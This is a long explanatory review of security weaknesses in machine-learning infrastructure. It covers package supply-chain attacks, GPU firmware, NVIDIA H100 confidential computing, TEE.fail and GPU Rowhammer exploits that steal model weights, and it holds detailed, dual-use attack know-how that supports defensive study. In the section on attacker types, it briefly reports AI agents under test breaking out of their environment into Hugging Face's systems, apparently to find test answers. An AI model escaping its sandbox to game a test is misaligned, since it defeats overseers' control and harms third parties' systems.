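# Security weaknesses of machine learning infrastructure: GPU firmware and training-software dependencies

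## The hardware and software beneath a training run

Machine learning infrastructure is the hardware and software on which developers train, serve and monitor models. Large models mostly run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at once, and NVIDIA supplies most of the GPUs in data centres. Each GPU carries firmware, software that runs on the GPU's own embedded processors, below the operating system. NVIDIA keeps the source code of that firmware closed. A large body of Python software runs above the firmware, and developers assemble it from open-source packages that other people maintain.

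People who work on AI security often claim that this stack is less secure than conventional software. In an early post making this argument, *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, Ladish and Heim wrote that AI systems have a very large attack surface (the places where an attacker could try to get in) because their software and hardware supply chains are so extensive. A reader replied that the drivers, libraries and frameworks are "usually the opposite of security-focused". Neither the post's argument nor the reply compares the stack with conventional software. Ladish and Heim cite the Linux kernel's 20 million lines of code, but ordinary web servers run on the same kernel, so its size doesn't distinguish the two.

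### From the training script to the container

A training job begins as a script that the developer's own staff write and usually keep private. Anyone who can change the script can copy the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or alter what the model learns.

The script imports packages. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined the code of 52 open-source language models and found 482 different packages, 94 of them from Python's standard library. A typical repository used about 39. Sixty per cent of the packages appeared in only one repository each, while torch, the package of the PyTorch framework, appeared in more than 40. The count is based on import statements, so it leaves out transitive dependencies, which are packages installed only because another package needs them.

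Outsiders can read most of this code, and they can also supply code of their own. The installer fetches packages by name from a package index, a public server to which anyone can upload. Python's main index is PyPI. A malicious package runs with the permissions of the person who installs it, so it can read any files and passwords that person can. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes how, in late 2022, attackers uploaded a package to PyPI under the same name as one that PyTorch's nightly builds took from a different index. The installer installed the malicious package instead, which sent out user names, environment variables and files from home directories.

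The release pipeline is the automated system that tests a package's source code, builds the package and publishes it to the index. An attacker who controls the pipeline can insert code into an official release without changing the public source. PyTorch's *Security Policy* describes the project's precautions. Each release build runs on a new machine that is discarded afterwards, starts from scratch instead of reusing cached parts, and uploads with credentials that the maintainers keep out of the repository's secret storage. These precautions slow builds and add a manual step to each release.

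PyTorch passes the heavy arithmetic to CUDA, NVIDIA's libraries for programming its GPUs. From here down, most of the stack's source code is not public. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) studied NVIDIA's hardware protection for data in use, and had to observe the closed CUDA runtime and user-mode driver indirectly, by loading modified libraries in front of them. This code handles data on its way to the GPU, so compromising it could expose the weights or change the results of the calculation.

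All of this usually runs in a container, which bundles a program with its libraries and separates it from other programs on the machine. Containers on a machine share one operating system kernel, whereas each virtual machine has its own, so containers provide weaker isolation. Most of the runtimes that start containers are open source. To give a container access to a GPU, NVIDIA's toolkit runs a helper program with full rights on the host before the container starts. One flaw in this helper is listed as CVE-2025-23266 in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The helper accepted a setting from the container's image, so a crafted image could make it load an attacker's code. In *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) tested 25 companies that rent out GPUs and could still exploit this flaw at several of them, although NVIDIA had fixed it. At those companies,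 the container ran inside a virtual machine, which the researchers took over but did not try to break out of.

### The driver, the GPU's firmware and the server board

The kernel driver is the part of the operating system that controls the GPU. It runs with the operating system's full privileges, so an attacker who controls the driver effectively controls the machine. NVIDIA began publishing the source of its Linux kernel driver in May 2022. The installer now picks the open version by default, and GPUs from the Blackwell generation onward work only with that version, according to NVIDIA's driver documentation.

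NVIDIA's open driver relies on a closed binary file for many functions that AMD and Intel implement in the Linux kernel, as Hackaday's *NVIDIA Releases Drivers With Openness Flavor* (2022) pointed out. That file is firmware for the GPU System Processor (GSP), an embedded processor on the GPU that handles initialisation and resource management. NVIDIA says it moved this work to the GSP to improve performance, because the GSP can access the GPU's internals faster than the CPU can. Data-centre models such as the A100 and H100 use the GSP by default. Another processor on the chip checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware before the GSP starts.

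Compromised GPU firmware could reach the server's main memory through direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device read and write that memory without involving the CPU. The IOMMU, hardware that sits between devices and memory, limits which parts of main memory a device can access. With strict limits, malicious firmware can reach only the GPU's own memory and the buffers that the driver shares with it. If the IOMMU is off or loosely configured, the firmware may also reach the operating system. Even with strict limits, a compromise is serious because, as Gu and colleagues note, code and data must be unencrypted in GPU memory for the GPU to work on them.

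*FAARM* (2025) describes MOLE, an attack on Arm's Mali GPUs in which injected firmware copied protected memory out at more than 40 megabytes a second. The same access let the attacker change a model's answers while the device appeared to work normally. Mali GPUs are mostly used in phones and other small devices, and the result does not show whether anyone could get malicious firmware onto a data-centre GPU.

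A server board also carries a baseboard management controller (BMC), a separate computer that can manage the server and update its firmware even when the server is off. The BMC's own firmware often comes from a third party. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's own attack team, working without source code, studied BMC firmware from American Megatrends, which supplies much of the server industry. With control of the BMC, the team changed the server's boot settings and got a command line on it without any user's password. The team could also switch off Secure Boot, which lets only approved system software start. An intruder who controls the BMC can keep access even after the operating system is completely reinstalled.

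### The network and the tools that watch the job

Large jobs run on many servers, which exchange intermediate results over a fast internal network. PyTorch sends these messages unencrypted and without checking authorisation, for what it calls "performance reasons". Anyone who can reach the program over the network can run code with the permissions of the user who started the job. The *Security Guide* for vLLM, a program for serving language models, repeats the warning because vLLM uses the same functions.

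The design works only where the network really is private. On one rented cluster, Nanos and colleagues ran a standard diagnostic query on the InfiniBand network, a type of fast interconnect that many training clusters use, and got back 532 machine names and endpoints, some belonging to other customers. Seeing a machine's name is not enough to run code on it. At another provider, however, outdated software and missing network rules made it possible to run code across customer accounts, which the testers demonstrated between two accounts of their own.

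NVIDIA's BlueField network cards are also computers, with their own processor cores and Linux system. Cloud providers often use them to isolate customers from one another. The default setting treats the server's administrator as trusted, but on a rented bare-metal server the administrator is one of the customers the card is supposed to isolate. Changes to the card's software survive reinstalling the server's operating system, so one customer's tampering could affect the next.

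Developers monitor a job with several other tools. Experiment trackers record the settings and error curves of each run, dashboards plot the load on the machines, and evaluation harnesses run test questions through the model and score its answers. Much of this software is open source and comes from companies and research groups. An intruder in a tracker or harness could learn what a laboratory is working on or falsify the results it uses to judge a model. Dashboards can leak data even without an intruder. At one provider, Nanos and colleagues found that the access key behind their own dashboard gave access to every customer's logs and metrics, including those of banks and a national intelligence agency.

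### Signed, open, tested and audited

People often confuse several properties of software when they discuss trust. *Signed* software comes with cryptographic proof that it originates from a given publisher. NVIDIA signs its GPU firmware, which protects against forgeries but not against flaws in the genuine version. *Open-source* software can be read by outsiders, though nobody may have read it. Even someone who reads the source must trust that the program they run was built from it. NVIDIA ships its open kernel driver in compiled form as a convenience, but users who want to be sure that it matches the source can compile it themselves.

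*Internally tested* means that the maker looked for flaws. AMD's *Helping Secure GPUs That Advance AI* describes a secure development process in which the company models possible attacks during design. An outsider cannot tell from this description what AMD examined or found, though the work may be excellent. A *public independent audit* is a review by someone other than the maker, with a published report that states its scope and findings. The scope matters as much as the publication. Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, published what they learned about NVIDIA's GPUs by watching the traffic between components and reading patents, but they had to leave some internal details unclear because the GPU-side code is proprietary.

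### Where an attacker starts

A malicious tenant rents capacity on the same hardware or network as the victim. The obvious targets for this attacker are containers, shared networks, BMCs that the provider left reachable, and leaks through shared hardware. A remote attacker has only an internet connection and needs an exposed service or a stolen password. An attacker who poisons packages never connects to the victim, because the victim's own installer fetches the malicious code.

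An insider works for the developer or the cloud provider and has legitimate access. Nanos and colleagues found that one provider they tested held a single key that gave full rights on every machine in the customer's cluster. Someone with physical access to the hardware, in the data centre or in transit, can tap the connections between CPU and GPU or swap components.

Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, similarly rank attackers by their level of access, from remote use of a program to possession of the hardware, and show how an attacker can gain the capabilities of a higher level by chaining flaws together. In their example, a crafted prompt triggers a bug in a library, the bug causes repeated memory accesses, and these flip bits in the model's weights. A remote user can therefore do something that would otherwise require running code on the machine. An attacker's money and skill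 matter as well. *Securing AI Model Weights*, the security company Irregular's summary of a study by its chief executive and the research institute RAND, counts 38 distinct attack vectors and estimates how feasible each is for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to states.

One recent case fits none of the five types well. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their research environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to their test. The attacker was the workload, which starts with access similar to a tenant's.

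### What "less secure" could mean

A GPU server contains nearly everything a conventional server does, plus a GPU stack, so its attack surface is almost necessarily larger. A more interesting and testable claim is that the added parts are less secure than comparable parts elsewhere.

The hardware comparison covers how well GPU and CPU platforms resist the same kind of attack, how much outside review their firmware has had, and how quickly fixes reach machines in use. BMC flaws matter little to this comparison because conventional servers use the same BMC firmware. In Axios' *Generative AI puts GPU security in the spotlight*, from March 2024, experts described the threats to GPUs as similar to those to CPUs, and the outlet found few reports of successful attacks on GPUs specifically. This could be because GPUs resist attacks well, because attackers have easier routes, or because victims did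 not notice.

Liu and colleagues compare how long vulnerabilities stay undisclosed in machine learning packages and in Python packages generally. Half of the vulnerabilities in their sample stayed undisclosed for more than 56.2 months, compared with 39 months for Python packages generally. The second figure comes from an earlier study by other researchers, so differences in date and method may account for part of the gap. The two groups also overlap, because a language model's code uses many ordinary Python packages.

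Raw CVE counts are a poor basis for such comparisons. Tenable's *CVE-2024-48063* records a CVE for PyTorch's lack of authorisation, which several parties dispute because they say the behaviour is intended. Analysts will therefore differ on whether to count it as a critical vulnerability or leave it out. Nanos and colleagues found that CVEs had risen across NVIDIA's and AMD's AI software, and thought the simplest explanation was that the code was changing faster and being used more.

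The remaining way to test the claim is to look at how often incidents happen and what causes them. Calculating a rate requires a denominator, such as the number of clusters in operation, and an incident is relevant to the claim only if it has the right kind of cause. According to Ladish and Heim, the Lapsus$ group probably relied on deceiving people when it broke into NVIDIA in 2022. That was a serious theft from the central supplier of AI hardware, but it is not evidence about GPU firmware.

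### Reasons offered for a gap

Nobody has established the size of this gap, and the explanations offered for it are still hypotheses. One is that the code is young, but one package vulnerability went undisclosed for more than four and a half years, and the BMC firmware that NVIDIA examined still had a password-leaking weakness that researchers had identified in 2013.

A second explanation is that developers put speed first. Smith and Ingram, of Sandia National Laboratories, think unsafe model files persist partly because the AI community cares mostly about how well models perform. In one documented case, PyTorch leaves messages unauthenticated for the sake of speed. The wish to avoid downtime may have a similar effect, since an expert told Axios that customers put off updates because they pay so much for GPU time. Stealthium's *GPUs, the next frontier* blames a "rush to scale", though Stealthium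 is a security start-up that stands to gain from this explanation.

Others point to research code that ends up in production without anyone paid to maintain it. PyTorch's *Security Policy* for TorchServe, its program for serving models, now includes a notice that no security patches are planned. Abandoned software is also common outside machine learning, so testing the hypothesis requires comparing how often projects are abandoned in machine learning and elsewhere, and how many people keep using them.

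NVIDIA's dominance could help or hurt security. A flaw in its firmware would affect a large share of the world's AI hardware at once, and customers have little leverage to press for openness because they have few alternatives. But a single vendor can fix a flaw once for everyone, and outside researchers can focus on its products, provided they can see enough of the firmware to find flaws.

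## What reverse engineering has shown about NVIDIA's closed firmware

Because NVIDIA's GPU firmware is closed, outsiders have to infer what it does from how it behaves. Gu and colleagues did this on the H100, a Hopper-generation GPU, focusing on confidential computing. This is hardware isolation meant to protect code and data in use, even from whoever controls the host machine. If it works, a customer can rent a GPU without trusting the cloud provider's administrators.

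GPU confidential computing depends on a similar CPU feature, which AMD sells as SEV-SNP and Intel as TDX. Both run the customer's software in a confidential virtual machine. The CPU encrypts this machine's memory so that neither the administrator nor the hypervisor (the program that runs the virtual machines) can read it. NVIDIA extends the protection by blocking the host from most of the GPU's memory. Data still has to travel over PCIe, the connection between CPU and GPU, and the GPU cannot read the virtual machine's encrypted memory directly. The virtual machine and the GPU therefore exchange data through a staging buffer in ordinary memory. The host can read and change this buffer, so secret data must be encrypted before it enters.

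The design assumes an attacker who may control the hypervisor, alter PCIe traffic, install different firmware on the GPU or reach the GPU through the BMC. It does not protect against an attacker who shuts the machine down or opens the chip package to probe the wiring inside.

### How the researchers observed closed components

Gu and colleagues added logging code to NVIDIA's open kernel driver and to a second open driver, which manages memory shared between the CPU and GPU. From the logs, they learned which processor on the GPU received each command and which encryption key protected it.

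CUDA uses OpenSSL, a public encryption library. The researchers loaded a modified copy of OpenSSL in front of CUDA, and this copy recorded every call while they ran a small CUDA program that reserved GPU memory, copied data and started a calculation.

They compared these records with NVIDIA's patents, which contain more technical detail than its white paper but use broad legal language. NVIDIA said in a conference talk that the Foundation Security Processor (FSP) handles attestation, but its patents assign the task to another processor, SEC2. The researchers could not determine which processor does it, though they point out that customers have to trust both anyway.

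This method shows a processor's inputs and outputs, but not what the firmware does in between. Disassembling the GSP binaries that NVIDIA ships with the driver would be a different and much slower kind of study.

The results cover only the H100 on an AMD host, with driver versions 550.54.15 and 570.86.15, each run in a separate virtual machine. The test server had two AMD processors and eight H100s, but its software supported confidential computing with only one GPU at a time.

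### The boot chain

When an H100 starts in confidential mode, its processors start one after another, and each checks NVIDIA's signature on the next one's firmware. Gu and colleagues took this sequence from an NVIDIA engineer's post on the company's developer forum, not from a published specification.

Some boards have an external root of trust, a separate Microchip controller that starts the boot chain by checking the firmware of the FSP, the GPU's own root of trust. The FSP's boot ROM, code fixed in the chip at manufacture, then checks the same firmware again. On these boards, an attacker who replaces the stored firmware would have to get past both checks. Nothing checks the boot ROM itself, so customers have to trust that NVIDIA got it right. A mistake there would be difficult or impossible to fix with an update.

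The FSP then starts the GSP. The driver first places two firmware images in unprotected memory: a loader and the resource manager, which does the GSP's main work. It sends the FSP the loader's address together with hashes (short fingerprints of the code), public keys and signatures. The FSP copies the loader before verifying its signature, so an attacker should gain nothing by changing the original after the copy. But the public keys arrive in the same message as the signatures, so the check is meaningful only if the FSP can independently recognise NVIDIA's keys. That step happens inside the GPU, where the researchers could not observe it.

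The loader copies the resource manager into GPU memory, verifies it and starts it. These checks rule out forged or altered GSP firmware, but not flaws in how the resource manager handles malicious input. Such flaws would matter because the resource manager receives commands through memory that the host can tamper with.

According to the forum post, the GSP finally starts SEC2, a processor that decrypts incoming data and erases memory. Gu and colleagues could not see how this happens or what the GSP checks beforehand, so their only source for this step was NVIDIA's description. The order may differ on newer GPUs, since the driver's code suggests that on Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, SEC2 can start the GSP.

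A valid signature also doesn't show that firmware is up to date, since NVIDIA signed its older releases too. All of these checks run inside the GPU, where the customer can't see their results.

### What GPU attestation proves

GPU attestation is meant to give the customer that information. The GPU produces a signed report that proves its identity and lists the firmware it has loaded. A verifier program inside the customer's virtual machine requests and checks the report.

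The verifier first checks the GPU's identity. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique private key into each GPU and issues a certificate for it, a signed statement that the key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA device. This certificate is part of a chain of five, up to NVIDIA's root certificate, in which each certificate is used to verify the one below it. Two come from the GPU and three from the driver. The verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy so a compromised driver cannot supply a false one. It also checks with an online NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

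The GPU signs the report with a separate attestation key, derived from a secret in the chip and measurements of its firmware. The report contains 64 measurement records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. It also gives the versions of the driver and the GPU's start-up firmware. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's reference values for those versions, checks NVIDIA's signature on them and compares them with the report. If everything matches, the customer can allow the GPU to accept work.

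A mismatch can occur even when no one has tampered with the GPU. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* lists a known issue in which attestation can fail because of one mismatched record, and Google and NVIDIA are working on a fix.

A successful attestation check shows that the customer is communicating with a genuine NVIDIA GPU running firmware on NVIDIA's approved list, provided the keys in the hardware stay secret. But NVIDIA certifies the device, runs the revocation service and publishes the reference values. Customers cannot compile the firmware and calculate the expected hashes themselves, because the source code is closed. Attestation would therefore not reveal a mistake or a deliberate weakness in firmware that NVIDIA released.

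Other security research depends on the same trust. *PAL\*M* (2026) proposes a way to attest to properties of generative models, and its security argument assumes that the H100 hardware is trustworthy.

### The registers that remain visible

Software controls a GPU by reading and writing its registers, small storage locations for settings and status. Normally the host's administrator can access them freely over PCIe. In confidential mode, a filter on the GPU is supposed to hide most of them.

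Gu and colleagues tested the filter by reading the whole 16-megabyte register space, four bytes at a time, which took 4,194,304 reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94 per cent of the reads returned a value other than zero and 80.25 per cent returned an error. With the mode on, 99.78 per cent returned zero and 0.19 per cent returned an error. The remaining 1,042 locations returned other values.

The filter works for most of the register space. Some registers have to stay visible so that the provider can manage the GPU, and the 1,042 may all be harmless. Nobody outside NVIDIA can confirm this, because the company doesn't document what most registers do. The researchers have asked NVIDIA what the 1,042 registers are for and why the host needs them.

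There may also be more than 1,042 readable registers, because the scan could not distinguish a readable register containing zero from a hidden one. The program only read registers, so it could not show which of them an attacker can change.

### Six paths between the virtual machine and the GPU

Before any work starts, the driver and the GSP agree on a shared secret and derive 44 encryption and signing keys from it. Six protect communication with the GSP, six protect communication with SEC2, and the other 32 belong to the copy engines, which move large amounts of data. Gu and colleagues found six paths that use these keys and assessed whether an attacker on the host could read or alter the data on each.

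| Path | Purpose | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Driver-to-GSP calls | Sending commands to the GSP and receiving its replies | Confirmed leak, possible tampering |
| Driver-to-GSP memory transfers | Copying small blocks of data | Low risk |
| Memory faults | Reporting invalid memory accesses | Low risk |
| Unified memory | Moving data automatically between main memory and GPU memory | Confirmed leak, possible tampering |
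| Memory scrubbing | Erasing GPU memory before reuse | Confirmed leak, possible tampering |
| CUDA | Carrying model weights, user data and the programs that process them | Undetermined |

To study the calls between the driver and the GSP, the researchers decoded 1,588 command types with the help of NVIDIA's development kit. The driver encrypts the content of each call but leaves the metadata in plaintext, including the addresses of the message queues and the pointers that mark the next message to read or write. An attacker on the host can therefore see when calls take place. When a message takes up more than one slot in the queue, the attacker can also infer the type of call with high accuracy. The researchers say an attacker might be able to make the GSP skip, repeat or reorder calls by changing the pointers, but they do not report having done this.

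Unified memory has a similar weakness during its setup. The driver sends SEC2 a series of signed commands that prepare 16 pairs of protected channels. The signatures cover the commands but not the pointers SEC2 uses to find them. An attacker could point SEC2 at different commands, although SEC2 should reject any that NVIDIA's driver had not signed. Once the protected channels are running, their pointers and commands are either encrypted or stored in protected GPU memory.

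Commands to erase memory are also signed, but the host can read them and so learn when the GPU is clearing data. The signals that report completion have no protection, because SEC2 can decrypt data but cannot encrypt it. In principle, a forged signal could make the driver treat memory as erased too early. Older drivers signed the erase commands with a key reused from another channel. Newer drivers have two keys just for erasing memory, including an encryption key that they don't yet use, which may mean that NVIDIA plans to encrypt the commands.

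The two low-risk paths reveal less. The researchers timed 4,394 memory transfers between the driver and the GSP (453 reads and 3,941 writes). Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, so someone watching the calls could tell large transfers from small ones, but not what they contained. NVIDIA could hide the difference by making all transfers take the same time or by adding random delays. For memory faults, the GPU encrypts the details but leaves visible a counter-like pointer that shows when a new fault has occurred. An attacker learns little from this because faults are rare.

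The CUDA path matters most to a model's owner because it carries the weights, but it is the one path on which Gu and colleagues could not reach a conclusion. They saw CUDA fetch keys for SEC2 and the copy engines, as expected if it encrypts the data properly. The rest happens inside closed libraries. They describe how the protection probably works but call their account "reasoned speculation".

Gu and colleagues did not recover weights, prompts or encryption keys. In their conference slides, they call NVIDIA's system a major step forward that protects bulk data but not always the context around it. That context could still be useful to an attacker. Before GPU traffic was encrypted, other researchers had reconstructed neural networks by watching memory and PCIe connections. Encryption makes this harder, and Gu and colleagues did not test whether the remaining metadata would be enough to reconstruct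 a network. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA's security team. Their paper includes no reply from the company and no information about whether it has fixed any of the problems.

When several H100s work together in confidential mode, the data they exchange over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, travels unencrypted for performance reasons. The newer Blackwell GPUs also encrypt NVLink traffic, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). A planned feature, Trusted I/O, would let the GPU read the virtual machine's private memory directly, without a staging buffer. Both generations still used staging buffers as of driver version 590, so Blackwell could share some of the H100's leaks, but Gu and colleagues did not test it.

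### TEE.fail

An attacker may not need a flaw in the GPU, because GPU confidential computing relies on the CPU's protection. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *TEE.fail* with an attack they first disclosed in October 2025. TEE stands for trusted execution environment, the general term for protected areas such as confidential virtual machines.

The researchers built an interposer, a device that sits between the processor and a memory module and lets an attacker watch the data passing between them. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. Theirs cost less than $1,000, used second-hand parts and required only simple soldering. They also controlled the server's operating system, so they could steer the data they wanted onto the module they were watching.

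Intel's server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same location always produces the same encrypted result. An attacker who sees enough of these results can build a dictionary that links them to the original data without breaking the encryption key. The researchers used this method to extract the key that underpins attestation from a fully updated Intel machine that Intel's service rated as trusted. They could then sign false reports for any computer, claiming that it was running a protected virtual machine. A post on the Ethereum research forum, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, puts the time needed at about 15 minutes.

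They then attacked NVIDIA's system by presenting a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own, alongside a forged Intel report. They did not extract a key from a GPU or forge a GPU report. Two applications, one for programming notebooks and one for a language model's user interface, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any protection. A customer of such a service would have received a genuine report about a GPU that was not processing their data.

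The researchers also attacked AMD's latest server processors and extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine. Neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix the problem. In its *TEE.fail* notice (2025), Intel confirms that the attack affects its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6, but considers physical attacks of this type out of scope. Intel told the researchers that it cannot change the memory encryption on existing processors with an update. AMD also considers the attack out of scope and plans no firmware update, according to the Ethereum forum post.

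How much this weakens GPU attestation depends on who has access to the server. If a customer trusts the provider's physical security and is mainly worried about other tenants or remote intruders, little changes. But some services let anyone contribute a server from anywhere and rely on attestation to prove that it is safe. For them, the attack defeats the purpose of attestation, because one stolen key is enough to impersonate many protected machines without the customer noticing. The same applies to a model developer who wants protection from the data centre's owner.

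Physical access isn't always necessary. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrates a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, an older generation than the ones in Gu and colleagues' server. The attack runs custom code on the security processor inside the CPU and extracts the secret from which AMD derives its attestation keys.

Some defences add information that attestation normally leaves out. Chuang and colleagues suggest verifying that a server is in a secure data centre, or accepting only specific processors whose location the customer knows. Several services are now introducing such checks. Other projects try to tie the GPU's report to the CPU's. Intel (2026) offers a service that checks a confidential virtual machine and its NVIDIA GPUs together. A draft internet standard by Kostal and colleagues (2026), *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile*, describes a combined report for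 Microsoft's Azure cloud that is meant to stop anyone from substituting a component. This would prevent an attacker from borrowing another machine's GPU report as long as the CPU's report is genuine. An attacker who has the CPU's attestation key could probably also forge the link between the reports, so customers would still need to know where the server is.

### Whether NVIDIA should disclose more

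One argument for secrecy is that it makes attacks harder. In *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user asked whether someone with physical access could intercept the unencrypted data on NVLink. The reply confirmed that this was possible, but added that NVLink is proprietary, so an attacker might struggle to find equipment that can decode it. TEE.fail is a reason not to rely on this for long, since intercepting memory traffic turned out to cost less than a hundredth of the earlier estimate. The comparison isn't exact, because the memory the researchers tapped follows a public standard and NVLink doesn't.

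A better argument for keeping the firmware closed is that if NVIDIA published the source, attackers could start searching it for flaws as soon as everyone else. NVIDIA would need time to fix the flaws people found, and customers who put off updates to avoid downtime would stay exposed for longer. NVIDIA may also want to keep its designs from competitors.

The firmware's protections don't depend on keeping the code secret. Publishing the source would not let anyone sign modified firmware, because signing requires NVIDIA's private key. Secrecy hinders academics, who have limited time and publish what they find, more than it hinders a state with a large budget and no intention of publishing. Gu and colleagues found the exposed metadata without NVIDIA's help, and a well-funded attacker could do the same.

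CPU makers' experience also suggests that outside scrutiny finds real problems. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen studies of flaws in AMD's and Intel's confidential computing, including public reviews by Google's security teams. The shorter list of such studies for NVIDIA's system could mean that it has fewer flaws or that fewer people have been able to examine it. The evidence from the H100 shows that its firmware is hard to check, but doesn't show that it is less secure than the equivalent code in a CPU.

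NVIDIA could resolve several open questions without releasing source code by documenting the 1,042 visible registers, explaining why SEC2 cannot encrypt its replies and describing how CUDA protects data on its way to the GPU. This would give attackers little they could not find out themselves, and it would let researchers test NVIDIA's claims directly. NVIDIA could also let independent reviewers examine the source privately and publish their findings. But customers would still have to trust NVIDIA's reference measurements, because checking them would require the source code and a build process that produces exactly the same firmware each time.

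## Laboratory attacks on GPU memory

Outsiders can study a GPU's memory even though the firmware is closed, because any program that runs on the GPU can read and write some of that memory. Researchers have used this access to attack other programs on the same GPU and, more recently, the host computer.

An early example is LeftoverLocals, which Sorensen and Khlaaf published in January 2024. Some GPUs did not clear their local memory, a small, fast store on the chip, between programs, so one program could read data left by the previous one. On an AMD card, Sorensen and Khlaaf used this to reconstruct a language model's answers to another user. The flaw affected GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination, but they did not find it in NVIDIA's. Apple fixed it in its latest chips, Qualcomm and Imagination released patches, and AMD announced an optional mode that clears local memory between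 programs.

Clearing memory prevents this kind of leak but not Rowhammer, an attack that exploits a physical weakness in memory chips to change data the attacker has no permission to access.

### How Rowhammer works

Computers and GPUs both use DRAM, memory that stores each bit as an electrical charge in a cell. The cells form rows, and the chip has to open a whole row to read any part of it. Each opening drains a little charge from nearby rows. The chip refreshes the charge in every row many times a second. But if a program opens a row often enough between two refreshes, a bit in a neighbouring row can flip between 0 and 1.

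Researchers described the effect in CPU memory in 2014, and a year later others used it to gain full control of a computer. Memory makers responded with target row refresh, a defence that tracks frequently opened rows and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers also open many decoy rows to keep it from tracking the rows used in the attack.

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) explains why GPUs looked like harder targets. An attacker has to know which addresses lie in neighbouring rows, and NVIDIA hides that layout even from the machine's administrator. A read from GPU memory also takes about 300 nanoseconds, compared with about 60 on a CPU, and the time between refreshes is often shorter.

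On NVIDIA's RTX A6000, a simple attack program could open rows only about 100,000 times between refreshes. The card's memory tracks 16 rows in each bank (a section of the chip that can have one row open at a time), so an attack must spread its openings across at least 17 rows. That leaves fewer than 6,000 openings per row, too few to flip even the weakest bit the researchers found, which needed 12,300.

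### GPUHammer

Lin and colleagues worked out the memory layout by timing reads from many pairs of addresses. Switching between two rows in the same bank causes a delay, so the slower pairs were in the same bank. To open rows faster, they ran many reads in parallel, as GPUs are built to do, which brought the rate close to the memory's limit of about 500,000 openings between refreshes.

The researchers attacked an A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 graphics memory. With ECC off, they flipped eight bits in the four banks they tested.

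A single bit flip can ruin a model. The researchers attacked five image-recognition models whose weights were 16-bit numbers. Five of the 16 bits hold an exponent, which sets the number's scale. Changing the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a small weight by 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. One such flip reduced the accuracy of one model, ResNet50, from 80.26 to 0.08 per cent, about the same as random guessing.

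These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, each aimed at a different weight. But after eight attempts, the models had already lost an average of more than 99 per cent of their original accuracy. The position of the bit mattered more than the number of attempts. Of the four flips the researchers tried, two did almost no damage because they landed in bits that barely change a weight. Models with 32-bit weights were also not seriously damaged, because none of the flips lined up with the highest exponent bit.

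The attack requires the attacker and the victim to take turns on the same GPU. It also requires a memory manager that immediately reuses freed memory, so that the attacker can release a block with a weak bit and have the victim's weights stored there. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs can be divided into partitions with separate memory, which would prevent this version of the attack. Confidential computing would prevent it too, because it assigns the whole GPU to one customer. An operator would also soon notice a model that gets nearly everything wrong.

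### GDDRHammer and GeForge

In spring 2026, two other groups used Rowhammer to attack page tables instead of weights. The GPU uses page tables to translate a program's virtual addresses into physical memory locations, which keeps programs out of each other's memory. NVIDIA GPUs store their page tables in ordinary GPU memory, so Rowhammer can change them too.

A flipped bit in a page table entry can map one of the attacker's virtual addresses to a different physical location. If that location holds another page table, the attacker can edit the table like ordinary data and add entries that point anywhere in GPU memory.

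GDDRHammer changes the lowest level of page tables. In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues change the directory one level up, which points to those tables. Both attacks achieve the same control, according to *GPU Memory Exploits*, a website about them. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that GeForge flipped 1,171 bits on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, and 202 on an A6000.

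Page table entries can also point to the computer's main memory. With the IOMMU off, both attacks could read and write all of it, which amounts to complete control of the machine. Turning the IOMMU on blocks this access.

### GPUBreach: from one flip to all GPU memory

A third attack, described in *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), gained control of the machine while the IOMMU was on. It again used an A6000 with ECC off. This configuration is realistic, since the researchers found two cloud providers that offered A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

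The researchers first searched six memory banks for weak bits and found 34. Nine were in positions that could usefully redirect a page table entry. The search took about three hours per usable bit.

To exploit one of these bits, the researchers had to get the driver to store a page table at the bit's location. The driver normally keeps page tables well away from programs' data, so an attacker can't open the rows next to them. But the area it reserves for them holds only 2 MB, and when that is full, the driver takes space from the pool that programs use. The researchers found a way to fill the reserved area without using much memory, and they used small delays to detect when the driver had created a new area. They could then leave the location with the weak bit free at the right moment, so that the driver put the next page tables there.

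Hammering the neighbouring rows then changed a page-table entry. In the case the researchers describe, the flip moved the physical address by 16 MB. The new address could fall in anyone's memory, so they rearranged their data and tried again until it pointed to one of their own pages, which usually took two or three attempts. They released that page and got the driver to put more page tables in it. They could then edit those tables through the corrupted entry and reach all of the GPU's memory. Excluding the search for weak bits, the process took 17 seconds on average.

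The researchers used this access to copy a language model's weights from a running server. They also stole secret keys from NVIDIA's encryption library, but succeeded in only 44 of 1,000 attempts because each key stays in GPU memory for less than a millisecond.

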